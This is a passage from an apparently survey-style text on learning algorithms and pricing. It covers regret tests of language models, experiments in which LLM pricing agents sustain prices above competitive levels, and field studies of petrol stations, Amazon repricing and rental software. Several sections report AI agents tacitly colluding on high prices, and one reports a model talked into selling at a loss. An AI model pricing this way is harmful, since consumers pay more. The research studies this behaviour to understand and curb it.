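Regret is a convenient test because it can be measured without knowing how an agent works. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave language models full-information feedback and measured their external regret. On a large share of payoff sequences, total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as the no-regret definition requires. The same was true in repeated games between models. But GPT-4 failed this test on some simple sequences, and a no-regret learner has to pass it on every sequence. Park and colleagues don't claim that language models are no-regret learners.

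The successes may come from imitating people. Suppose the training text records the decisions of people who usually, but not always, choose the option that has done best. Under certain assumptions about training, a model that imitates them behaves like follow the perturbed leader, a no-regret rule that adds a random number to each action's total payoff and plays the action with the highest sum. The randomness helps with the alternating payoffs in the section on regret, where the action with the highest total always earned nothing in the next round. If the random numbers are much larger than that action's half-point lead, the choice is almost a coin flip and earns about half a point per round.

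Developers could also train models to have low regret. Park and colleagues train models to minimize regret directly, so nobody has to label the right actions. In a very small model, with a single layer of the attention mechanism that language models use, this training can produce the follow-the-regularized-leader algorithm. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) studies the same approach for swap regret, which would give the stronger equilibrium guarantee. It also reports that models without such training still struggle with simple repeated decisions.

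Training helps under bandit feedback too. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on 50-round tasks did about as well as UCB and other standard algorithms, even over 300 rounds. Models trained on UCB's choices did better than models trained only on rewards. But each action's payoffs came from a fixed distribution, the setting UCB was designed for. In the winner-takes-all market of the previous section, two copies of UCB ended near the highest possible price, and language models trained to imitate UCB might do the same.

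### Forecasting or repeating what worked

In 2025 Elif Akata and colleagues published tests of language models in repeated two-by-two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner had defected once, as a grim trigger strategy would. It did worse in the battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which each player prefers a different equilibrium. When its partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 didn't alternate with it. A fictitious player would also fail to alternate, because it would see its partner choose each option half the time and, after a few rounds, stick to its own favourite.

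GPT-4 coordinated better when prompted to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. This suggests it could forecast the pattern but didn't use the forecast without such a prompt. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes this kind of problem as broken links between observations, beliefs and actions.

Researchers can tell which rule an agent's choices resemble only in situations where the rules predict different choices. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared their agents in the naming games with fictitious play and with a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses the name that has earned it the most. Suppose an agent has said A three times while its partners said B. Fictitious play predicts that the agent will now say B. Reinforcement learning predicts that it will drop A, but not that it will favor B over any other name it hasn't tried.

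*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) includes reinforcement learning and fictitious play among the alternatives it fits to the choices of people and language models. It also includes experience-weighted attraction, which combines the two. This rule has a parameter for how much weight a player gives to what the actions they didn't take would have earned. When the weight is zero, the rule is a form of reinforcement learning, and when it is one, the rule behaves like a version of fictitious play.

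### Sampling from beliefs

Kang asks what would happen if language models were approximately Bayesian. The players in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem best-respond to their full beliefs about their opponents. Kang argues that a language model, which samples its answers at random, behaves more like a player who draws one possible opponent from its beliefs and best-responds to that one.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss from doing this is at most

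$$D_t = 1 - \sum_g p_t(g)^2,$$

where $p_t(g)$ is the probability the agent gives to opponent strategy $g$ in round $t$. $D_t$ is the chance that two independent draws differ. If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, it loses at most 0.18. At 0.99 and 0.01, it loses at most 0.02. As evidence accumulates, the agent therefore comes close to best-responding.

The theorem states that if every player learns in this way, play eventually comes within any chosen distance of a Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game. The distance depends mostly on the next few rounds, because each later round counts half as much as the one before. The theorem relies on these main premises:

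1. Each agent considers a finite list of strategies, and the opponent's actual strategy is on the list.
2. Play eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would call for a different response.
3. The agent finds a best response for all future rounds, not just the next one, and carries it out.
4. The game is outside a class of conflicts, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which learning and optimizing are incompatible.

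The first premise is doubtful when both players are language models. The opponent is also sampling from its beliefs and changing its plans, so its strategy may be far more complicated than anything on a short list. Its strategy also changes if a developer updates the model or edits the prompt. Kang considers the second premise easy to justify for the lists in the experiments, because one unexpected action rules out a strategy. But an opponent that chooses partly at random could lead the agent to rule out the listed strategy closest to the opponent's.

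The third premise is also questionable. Khurram Yamin and colleagues, whom Kang cites, found that language models' decisions often don't fit the probabilities they state. In Kang's own experiments, the model only names the strategy it thinks its opponent is following. A separate program then simulates the possible responses and picks the one with the highest payoff.

The experiments used Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games between two copies of the same agent. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. The other three involved shops taking turns to run promotions, a helper whose beneficiary could shirk, and a seller who could cheat on quality. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and Kang examined rounds 190 to 200. In the tests of cooperation, the prompt described a cooperative plan and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it.

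| Method | Chose equilibrium actions of either kind | Followed the cooperative plan | Followed the plan without being told the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly, without reasoning | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the next move, then choose | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Name a strategy, then let the program plan | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first column counts actions from either an equilibrium of the stage game or the cooperative plan, so constant defection and constant cooperation both score 100% in the prisoner's dilemma. The failures in the second column are unsurprising, at least in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is the best response to any prediction of the next move. The results show that Qwen can recognize a strategy from a list well enough for a planning program to use, but not that it would plan this way by itself.

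Even if all the premises held, the theorem wouldn't predict prices, because patient sellers have equilibria at both the competitive price and the monopoly price.

### The first pricing experiments

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer began the work on language-model pricing in 2024 by putting GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the design in detail. Each run lasted 300 rounds. The agents saw up to 100 rounds of prices and their own sales and profits, but didn't know the demand formula. They could pass notes to themselves from one round to the next. The researchers also varied the currency units, because a language model might respond differently to 1.80 and 18.00.

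The experiment used two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both asked for long-run profit, but the first warned against actions that would undermine profitability, while the second encouraged exploration and mentioned that a lower price can sell more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price.

The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their behaviour, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the market again. The agent then charged more, which shows that concern about price wars raises prices but not that a price cut would start one. Agents also tended to follow a rival's price cuts and increases. This looks like reward and punishment, but the Q-learners also responded to price cuts, and most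 of them could still have profited by deviating.

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second, only 29% ended above the competitive price. Adding a warning to the prompt lowered prices but did not eliminate the markup. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits lowered them more, to near the competitive level.

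### One model, two outcomes

Bichler and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash in their winner-takes-all market with several set-ups and showed that the set-up can strongly affect prices. This section compares two of these set-ups, here called the "record agent" and the "summary agent".

| | Record agent | Summary agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Both sellers' prices in the last 100 rounds | Average results for each of its own prices |
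| What it answers | One price | A probability for each of 21 prices |
| How often it decides | Every round | Every 25 rounds |
| Prompt | Stresses profit | Neutral |
| Consumers' share of the surplus when it faces a copy of itself | 15% | 95% |

The prompt isn't the main reason for the gap, because a version of the summary agent with the profit-oriented prompt, deciding every 50 rounds, also ended near the competitive price. To separate the effects of the other differences, Bichler and colleagues changed the record agent one feature at a time in the market with differentiated products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price index, as did summarizing the history, and doing both lowered it further. All the changes together brought it to 0.13. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because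 each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely between them.

The agents discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes when they saw the full record, including the rival's prices, but in only 3% to 6% when they saw just a summary of their own results. Agents with the full record sometimes rejected a profitable undercut because they expected the rival to respond with lower prices. Agents with the summary searched for the prices that had earned them the most.

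Summary agents also outearned four of the standard learning algorithms from the previous section. They took 71% to 72% of total profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting the algorithms before they settled. Learners that use their rival's prices are harder to exploit. In one 300-round run, a full-information algorithm called coin betting kept its price a step or two below a record agent's and took 71% of the profit.

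### A formula for the summary agent

Bichler and colleagues also looked for a simple rule that reproduces the summary agent's choices. Their best candidate gives each price a score:

$$\text{score}(k) = R_k - a\,F_k - b\,\max(k-m,\,0).$$

The prices are numbered from lowest to highest. $R_k$ is the profit from price $k$, with recent rounds counting more, and $F_k$ measures how often that price recently failed to sell. The last term penalizes prices above $m$, the price the agent has used most lately, and the penalty grows with each step above $m$. The weights $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the model's choices. The rule turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula and sometimes tries slightly higher prices. It then mixes the result with the agent's recent choices, so its behaviour changes gradually.

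The fitted weight on failures was close to zero, so the agent's prices fall because of its caution about higher prices. When two such agents compete, whichever charges less takes every sale. Recent profits then favour lower prices, and the agents' caution discourages them from raising prices again.

When this rule replaced the language model in simulated markets, its final prices differed from the model's by 0.020 on average, about one and a half steps of the price grid. The alternatives, which included a version of fictitious play, were off by 0.033 to 0.074. The worse fit is unsurprising for fictitious play, which responds to rival prices that the summary agent never saw. The rule is closer to reinforcement learning, but it also treats prices as ordered. It isn't a no-regret rule, since its regret never shrinks against some fixed sequences of rival prices. It also fails to describe the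 record agent, for which nobody has found a comparable formula.

### Four vendors in one market

Lee extended the differentiated-products market to four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran each mix of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Sellers using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite captured 72%, and those using a small DeepSeek model captured 24%.

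Sellers using GPT-5 nano earned less than they would have in competition, but their customers didn't benefit, because the average price of 2.62 was so high that many buyers bought nothing. These agents tried to stay near their rivals' prices without calculating profits, and market prices followed whichever firm had moved last.

Claude and Gemini did most of their adjusting in the first 30 rounds. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude only 18%. A seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others keep theirs unchanged raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. The agents may therefore have been avoiding price wars that were unlikely to start, although Lee measured only the immediate response.

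In four of the Gemini markets, the price never moved from its opening level of 3.00. Each seller earned about 0.034 a round, less than half the competitive profit, and the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. By the market's demand formula, any one of them could have earned about 0.54 by cutting its price to 1.80. This resembles the self-confirming equilibrium of the commuters who never tried the empty road, except that here a single experiment would have raised profit sixteenfold.

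Lee used only one prompt and each vendor's cheapest model, with as little reasoning as the vendor allowed, so these results don't rank the vendors. In Bichler and colleagues' winner-takes-all market, without reasoning, the larger GPT-5.6 Terra kept prices at the ceiling for almost the whole run. With medium reasoning, the price stayed high, but one of the two sellers took 96% of the profit. These were single runs, but they suggest that the drifting prices came from GPT-5 nano in particular, and that more reasoning doesn't necessarily make prices competitive.

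### Do differences between agents bring prices down?

Competing shops may well buy pricing software from different vendors. Lee compared each market with mixed models to the average of the single-model markets for those models.

| Models in the market | Profit index | Average when each model meets only itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
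| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| DeepSeek and GPT | −11% | 4% |
| All four | 2% | 40% |

Overall, mixing made no significant difference. Markets with two Gemini sellers did better than their components, perhaps because Gemini opened at the highest price and the others settled near it. None of the seven differences remained significant in Lee's main test after correcting for multiple comparisons. The drop in profits with all four models is the most convincing, since it was almost the same in two separate batches of runs. But that market always included GPT-5 nano, and only 11 of the 100 runs with this model settled down, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. The low profits may therefore come from that model rather than the number of vendors.

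In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini kept prices up, but DeepSeek earned more. Gemini charged 1.85 on average, while DeepSeek charged 1.79.

A 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee summarizes, supports the same conclusion. Models played in pairs and chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs from different vendors colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, reach a different conclusion, but most of the differences they test are not differences between vendors. Their main agents run an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion weights in the same market, with ten runs per condition. The table shows their average prices on the price index, calculated from the competitive and monopoly prices for each number of sellers.

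| Sellers | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| One patient agent, one told to ignore the future | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 0.42 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 0.26 |

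Differences in patience and information lowered prices considerably, while a difference in model size hardly affected them. The result for patience is the least surprising, because one of the two sellers had instructions to care only about current profit.

The result for information is harder to explain. Keppo and colleagues predicted its direction from a model in which a seller notices a rival's price cut with probability $\rho$ and both then compete forever. High prices are an equilibrium if the discount factor satisfies

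$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D - \pi^C}{\pi^D - \pi^C + \rho\,(\pi^C - \pi^N)},$$

where $\pi^D$ is the profit from undercutting, $\pi^C$ the profit from keeping prices high and $\pi^N$ the competitive profit. With the profits in the first section and $\delta = 0.95$, the monopoly price is an equilibrium even if sellers notice only 4% of price cuts. In the experiment, a seller that couldn't see its rival's price could still notice a cut from the fall in its own sales. Equilibrium theory therefore allows much higher prices than the agents reached. The effect of the history format that Bichler and colleagues found is a more likely explanation.

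Keppo and colleagues also paired language-model agents with Q-learners. Prices didn't settle within 1,000 rounds and stayed 2% to 8% above the competitive level. But Q-learners typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, so those still learning had barely started. The low prices may be due more to the Q-learners' lack of training than to any basic incompatibility between the two kinds of algorithm.

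Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which makes their results for larger markets look more competitive than they are. By that standard, five sellers charged only 3% too much, but the competitive price for five sellers is about 1.31, so they charged about 15% too much. With three sellers, prices reached the full monopoly level.

Unequal information does not always lower prices either. Bichler and colleagues paired a record agent with an agent that saw only summaries and answered with probabilities, but decided every round. When the second agent could see its rival's prices, the market price stayed near the ceiling of 0.36. When it couldn't, the price moved in cycles and averaged 0.26, still far above the competitive range's upper limit of 0.126. The record agent repeatedly raised its price, the other followed with a lower price, and the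 record agent briefly undercut it to win back customers. The agent with less information earned 71% of the profit over the last 100 rounds, although this too was a single run.

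## What do data from real markets show?

Researchers studying real markets usually see only prices and often have to work out which sellers use an algorithm, whereas in a simulation they know each seller's algorithm. German petrol stations are among the easiest sellers to study because they have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. Assad, Clark and colleagues used these reports in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the first large field study of pricing software and competition.

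### German petrol stations

Adaptive pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record lists the buyers. Assad and colleagues therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, describe its four markers: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals' changes, and the responses to crude oil prices and local weather. For each marker, the researchers found the week in which a station's behaviour shifted most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

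Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit. A good manager, for example, might buy the software and also raise margins for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. That share reflects support from headquarters, which should have little to do with one station's local circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, and that the gain came from stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted and did not rise where only some did.

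In an earlier draft (2021), Assad, Clark and colleagues used three markers instead of four and counted 30% of stations as adopters. Their estimate for markets with two stations was nearly the same, at 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre.

In two-station markets, stations gained when both adopted the software but not when only one did, which is the best evidence that it weakened competition. If the software had only improved demand predictions, a lone adopter should have gained too. Once both stations had adopted, each became more likely to answer the other's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. The simulated Q-learners in the section on high prices often cut their prices after a rival's rise as well as after a cut. The stations' behaviour is closer to price matching, which makes undercutting pointless whether an algorithm learned the rule or a programmer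 wrote it.

### The year before margins rose

According to the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the algorithms. The stations' responses to price cuts changed at about the same time. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the algorithms were gradually learning not to compete, as Calvano and colleagues' learners did.

But those learners needed about 850,000 rounds. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes only 3,650 changes a year. If the German algorithms learned to keep prices high within a year, they must have learned much faster than a Q-table does, or from more than one station's experience. A vendor could train its software on data from all its customers. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from a single company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they can't see whether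 two neighbouring stations used the same product.

People may also have done some of the learning. The vendor might have updated the software, or managers might have loosened the limits they set at first. The data can't rule out either explanation. They also don't show how long the higher margins lasted, because they end in December 2018, about 18 months after most stations adopted the software. For a typical pair of stations, they therefore cover only about the first six months of higher margins.

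### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

Amazon lists all offers of the same product on one page and assigns the main purchase button to one of them, usually one of the cheapest. Sellers therefore compete in something close to the winner-takes-all market described in the earlier sections. Many hire repricing companies, whose software tracks rivals' prices and adjusts the seller's own within minutes.

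Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses data from one such company. Sellers that started repricing lowered their prices by 17%, and market prices fell by 10%. Most of the rules were very simple and undercut the cheapest serious competitor by a small amount, but never went below a chosen minimum. Some sellers added a reset, which raises the price back to a chosen maximum once it reaches the minimum or at a set time. When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4%.

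These rules produce a saw-tooth price pattern like the Edgeworth cycle. In one of Musolff's examples, Amazon and another seller of the same running shoe undercut each other by pennies and then raised their prices again, about every hour and forty minutes. Other cycles last a day. In those, sellers usually raise their prices again around 4 a.m. Chicago time, when few people are shopping and a high price loses them few sales.

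Maskin and Tirole's theory of price cycles doesn't fit well here. It requires sellers to randomize over when to raise their prices, which repricing software doesn't let them do, and the same seller tends to lead prices up every time. Musolff instead models sellers who each choose a pricing rule and leave it running. Suppose the cheaper of two sellers serves the whole market, buyers demand $20-p$ units at price $p$, and production costs nothing. The monopoly price is then 10 and the monopoly profit is 100. The sellers take turns changing their prices. One always undercuts the other by 1. The other also undercuts by 1, unless that would mean charging 4, in which case it resets its price to 16.

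The market price falls from 15 to 5 and the cycle begins again. Over the cycle's 12 moves, the sellers together average about 89 a round, close to the monopoly profit. The undercutter earns 50 of this and the resetter only 38, because nobody buys from the resetter when it raises its price to 16. Klein's Q-learners with 25 prices ended up in the same unequal roles, but here no algorithm has learned anything, and neither seller punishes the other.

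The arrangement works only when the two sellers use different rules. Two undercutters drive the price down to cost, and so do two resetters who choose their limits in their own interest. Musolff uses Kandori and colleagues' model of rare mistakes to predict how the population of sellers will change, and finds that it tends towards a mixture of the two rules. Prices could therefore rise considerably as resetting spreads. Price cycles are still fairly rare, even among products with at least one repricing seller.

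A pricing rule based on a rival's price can also fail badly. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) describes two booksellers on Amazon. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first one's. Each pair of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the price of a book about flies eventually reached nearly $24 million.

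### Fast and slow retailers

Brown and MacKay's main evidence comes from hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large American online retailers, collected between April 2018 and October 2019. Some of the retailers updated their prices much more often than others.

| Retailer | When it can change prices | Average price of the same product, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | |
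| B | Within the hour | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week | 33% higher |

The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than it otherwise would have, and B did so 34% more often.

The two-seller market from the first section shows how a difference in speed can raise prices. Suppose one seller sets its price once a week and the other responds almost at once with its most profitable price. The slow seller can't gain customers by undercutting, because its rival will respond before many of them notice. Its best price is about 1.64, and the fast seller's best response is about 1.55. The slow seller then earns 0.237 a round and the fast one 0.295. If they set prices at the same time, each would charge 1.473 and earn 0.223.

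Brown and MacKay fitted a model of this kind to the five retailers and calculated that prices were 5% higher, and profits 10% higher, than if all five had set prices simultaneously. These figures depend on the model being right. The retailers also differ in costs, delivery and customers, so differences in pricing speed may account for only part of the price gaps in the table.

In a later theoretical model, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) gives the fast seller a rule that lasts many periods and rewards its rival for keeping prices high. Such a seller can raise prices by itself, even against a rival that cares only about today's profit, and can earn more than it would from full collusion. In simulations, rivals using a learning rule quickly settled on the high prices. The German results don't fit this theory easily, since one fast station among slower ones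 had no effect on margins. Brown and MacKay suggest that prices rose in Germany because both stations had committed to automatic responses, or because they colluded. But automatic responses alone should have raised margins soon after adoption, and the rise was delayed, which counts against the first explanation.

### Rental software

Landlords' pricing software is a different case, because many competing landlords take recommendations from the same company rather than each learning alone from their own profits. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, RealPage has had more than 80% of the market for this software since it bought its main rival's product in 2017. A landlord who follows RealPage's advice resembles a player in a correlated equilibrium who receives a private recommendation from a mediator. Unlike that mediator, RealPage also holds data from the landlord's competitors.

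Pooled data can raise rents without collusion. If the software correctly shows every landlord that demand is strong, each has reason to charge more whatever the others do. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found clear signs of this effect in American rents from 2005 to 2019. Landlords who used the software lowered rents more than other landlords in downturns and raised them more in recoveries. An earlier version of the paper also reports that in recoveries, cities where more landlords used the software had higher rents and emptier buildings.

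Calder-Wang and Kim also tested for coordination. They estimated how tenants choose between buildings and compared different accounts of how landlords set rents. Each account implies a different markup, and so a different cost of running each building. They looked for the account whose implied costs behave as costs should, for example by not changing merely because a building's competitors have changed. The evidence favoured the account in which users of the same software maximize their joint profit. On this estimate, coordination added $25 a month per home to the rent of 4.2 million homes, or nearly $1.3 billion a year.

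*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the Council of Economic Advisers, calculates what coordination would cost but doesn't test whether it happened. It also isn't independent confirmation, because its appendix takes the figures for tenants' sensitivity to rent from Calder-Wang and Kim. In those figures, a 1% rise in one building's rent reduces demand for that building by 4.79%, while a 1% rise in all rents reduces total demand by 1.93%. A landlord acting alone would therefore choose a margin of 1/4.79, or 21% of the rent, and landlords acting as one would choose 1/1.93, or 52%. The Council places users of the software between these extremes according to how many landlords use it.

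An effect of $25 a month is small compared with such a wide range. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, in work described by PYMNTS, offer an explanation. When most apartments are occupied, a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants to rivals, because they have few vacancies. Landlords then have less to gain from coordinating.

Calder-Wang and Kim's test compares specific models of how landlords behave, and its result could change if landlords knew more or less about demand than those models assume. With two more colleagues, they have begun to address this in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026). They use Bayes correlated equilibrium, a version of correlated equilibrium for players with private information. It covers all the rents that landlords might set without colluding, whatever the software tells them, so rents outside that range would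 point to collusion.

### Inferring values from low regret

Sellers on Amazon also bid for advertising, and algorithms that learn to bid may affect prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) simulates learning algorithms that choose prices and advertising bids together. When shoppers compared few products, the algorithms learned to bid less against each other, and the savings led to prices below the competitive level. Prices rose above that level when shoppers compared more products, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Zhao and Berman found a matching pattern in Amazon data, but according to Zhao's slides, they had to guess which sellers used algorithms, based on how closely their prices moved with other sellers' prices.

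Search advertising offers better data. The company that runs the auction sees every bid and can work out how many clicks a different bid would have won, but it doesn't see how much a click is worth to each advertiser. Economists have usually inferred this value by assuming that bidders are in equilibrium, which is doubtful when bidders are still learning. In 2015 Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos showed how to infer it by assuming only that a bidder's external regret is small, and they applied their method to auctions run by Microsoft.

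Let $P$ and $C$ be the average clicks and cost from the bids an advertiser actually made, and let $P(b')$ and $C(b')$ be what it would have averaged by always bidding $b'$. If a click is worth $v$, the advertiser's regret is at most $r$ when

$$v\,[P(b')-P] - [C(b')-C] \le r \quad \text{for every bid } b'.$$

Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day for $60. A higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $84, and a lower one 80 clicks for $42. If the advertiser has no regret, the 20 extra clicks weren't worth more than the extra $24, so a click is worth at most $1.20. The last 20 clicks it bought were worth at least the $18 they cost, so a click is worth at least $0.90. Allowing for a regret of up to $2 a day widens the range to between $0.80 and $1.30.

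The method can also reveal regret. If the higher bid would have cost only $76, a bidder with no regret would have to value a click at no more than $0.80 and no less than $0.90, which is impossible, so the bidder's regret must be at least $1 a day. The method therefore yields a set of possible pairs of values and regrets, as Hartline explains. An analyst who wants a single estimate can take the value that requires the least regret.

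Noam Nisan and Gali Noti tested the method in 2017 with people bidding in a laboratory auction, where the experimenters knew the true values. It was at least as accurate as the usual equilibrium method, though it needs weaker assumptions. Bidders with high values did keep their regret low, but those with low values bid too much. In 2021 Noti and Syrgkanis used regret-based models to predict bids in Microsoft's auctions. The models did about as well as standard machine learning when conditions stayed the same as in the training period, and clearly better when they had changed. This doesn't show that the models predict better than equilibrium models do, because the comparison was with machine learning.

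A regret-based estimate also takes the other bidders' actions as given, so an advertiser that bids low because it fears a bidding war will look like one that places little value on clicks. Similarly, colluding sellers in the regret audit could look like sellers with high costs.

### What market data can't identify

Very different algorithms can produce the same prices. Prices that fall and regularly jump back up could come from firms in Maskin and Tirole's equilibrium, from Klein's Q-learners or from Musolff's two simple rules. Musolff could tell them apart largely because he knew which options the repricing software offered. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of repricing companies by Giacomo Calzolari and Philip Hanspach in which 27% described their algorithms as self-learning. This label could cover anything from reinforcement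 learning to a demand forecast that updates itself.

Researchers also can't tell from prices whether an algorithm is still learning. A fixed strategy and a learner that has settled on one look the same until something changes. When behaviour changes, the cause may be the algorithm's learning, a software update or new instructions from a manager. Dated records of updates would help researchers tell these causes apart, but studies of petrol and online retail have had to rely on prices.

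The hardest thing to learn from market data is how an algorithm would respond to prices its rivals never try. Researchers can force a price cut in a simulation, but a real fuel station usually cuts its price for a reason, such as cheaper wholesale fuel, and its rival may be responding to the same reason. Accidents can sometimes substitute for a forced change. The repricing company's computers were occasionally too overloaded to carry out scheduled resets, so Musolff could compare days when a reset happened with days when a scheduled reset was missed. Competitors' prices were 1.2% higher after a reset. This comparison shows the response to only one kind of price change, though, and a strategy that discourages one deviation may not discourage another.

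The examples in which researchers know the algorithm and the market is real are small. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. The shop had no rival adjusting its own prices, so the trial provides little evidence about how such agents compete.

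### Letting people choose the algorithm

Laboratory experiments can test a known algorithm against human rivals. In Normann and colleagues' experiment, 300 participants acted as firms in markets with two sellers. Firms could charge any whole number from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm if its price was no more than 4. Each participant played five repeated games, usually against different people, and after each round the game had a 95% chance of continuing.

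A third of the participants set all their prices themselves. Another third could hand over their pricing to an algorithm for a whole game. The rest could ask for its recommendations and overrule them. The algorithm was a Q-learner that had finished training and no longer learned. It charged the monopoly price of 4 if both firms had charged 4 in the last round or both had charged 1, and otherwise it charged 1. If a rival undercut it, it therefore charged 1 in the next round, and it returned to 4 after a round in which both firms had charged 1. Participants practised against it and saw how much it had earned in an earlier experiment.

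Between 45% and 86% of participants used the algorithm, depending on the game and on whether they could overrule it. Fewer did so as they gained experience. Where participants had to hand over control completely, firms earned these average profits per round, with the row firm's listed first.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival sets its own prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses the algorithm** | 120, 120 | 57, 95 |
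| **Sets its own prices** | 95, 57 | 50, 50 |

On average, a firm earned more by using the algorithm, whatever its rival did. But a firm that used it alone earned much less than its rival. In about a third of these mixed markets, the human charged 3 to take every customer, charged 1 during the punishment round, and then started again. This earned the human 105 a round and the algorithm's user 15. The human would have earned 120 by charging 4. Normann and colleagues conclude that these participants wanted to beat their opponents even if it meant earning less themselves. Many users who had been undercut this way had good reason to doubt that the algorithm was worth using again.

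In the first game, prices were higher among participants who could delegate fully to an algorithm than among those who had no algorithm. By the last game, participants without an algorithm had learned to cooperate by themselves, and their average price was 3.1, compared with 2.7 among those who could delegate and 2.2 among those who received recommendations.

Recommendations lowered prices because participants followed them selectively. After any undercutting, the algorithm recommended a price of 1 until both firms charged 1 in the same round. Participants often charged more, which kept the recommendation at 1, in one case for 21 rounds. German stations that adopted pricing software when their rivals hadn't didn't raise margins either, but their managers may not have had the same motives as these participants. An employer can replace a manager who gives up profit to beat a rival, and can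 decide whether managers may overrule the software.

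## Do reinforcement learners cooperate in social dilemmas?

Reinforcement learners usually learn to defect in social dilemmas, which are games like the prisoner's dilemma where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if nobody does. By contrast, the people who set their own prices in Normann and colleagues' experiment had learned to keep prices high together by their last game. Reinforcement learners that ignore how their actions affect what others learn should end up defecting, even though repetition makes cooperation an equilibrium for patient players, and most experiments find that they do. The main exceptions are some Q-learners that remember the last round, and learners that deliberately influence how their partners learn.

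### Why following the gradient leads to defection

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player earns 1, plus 2 if its partner cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. If it cooperates with probability $p$ and its partner with probability $q$, its expected payoff is

$$V = 1 + 2q - p.$$

A naive policy-gradient learner treats $q$ as fixed and changes $p$ in whichever direction raises $V$. The derivative of $V$ with respect to $p$ is always −1, so every step lowers $p$. The partner's steps lower $q$ in the same way.

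| Both cooperate with probability | Payoff to each | If one player lowers its probability by 10 points | If both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.6 for that player | 1.4 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.5 for that player | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 for that player | 1.0 |

Each step gains a player 0.1, and its partner's matching step costs it 0.2.

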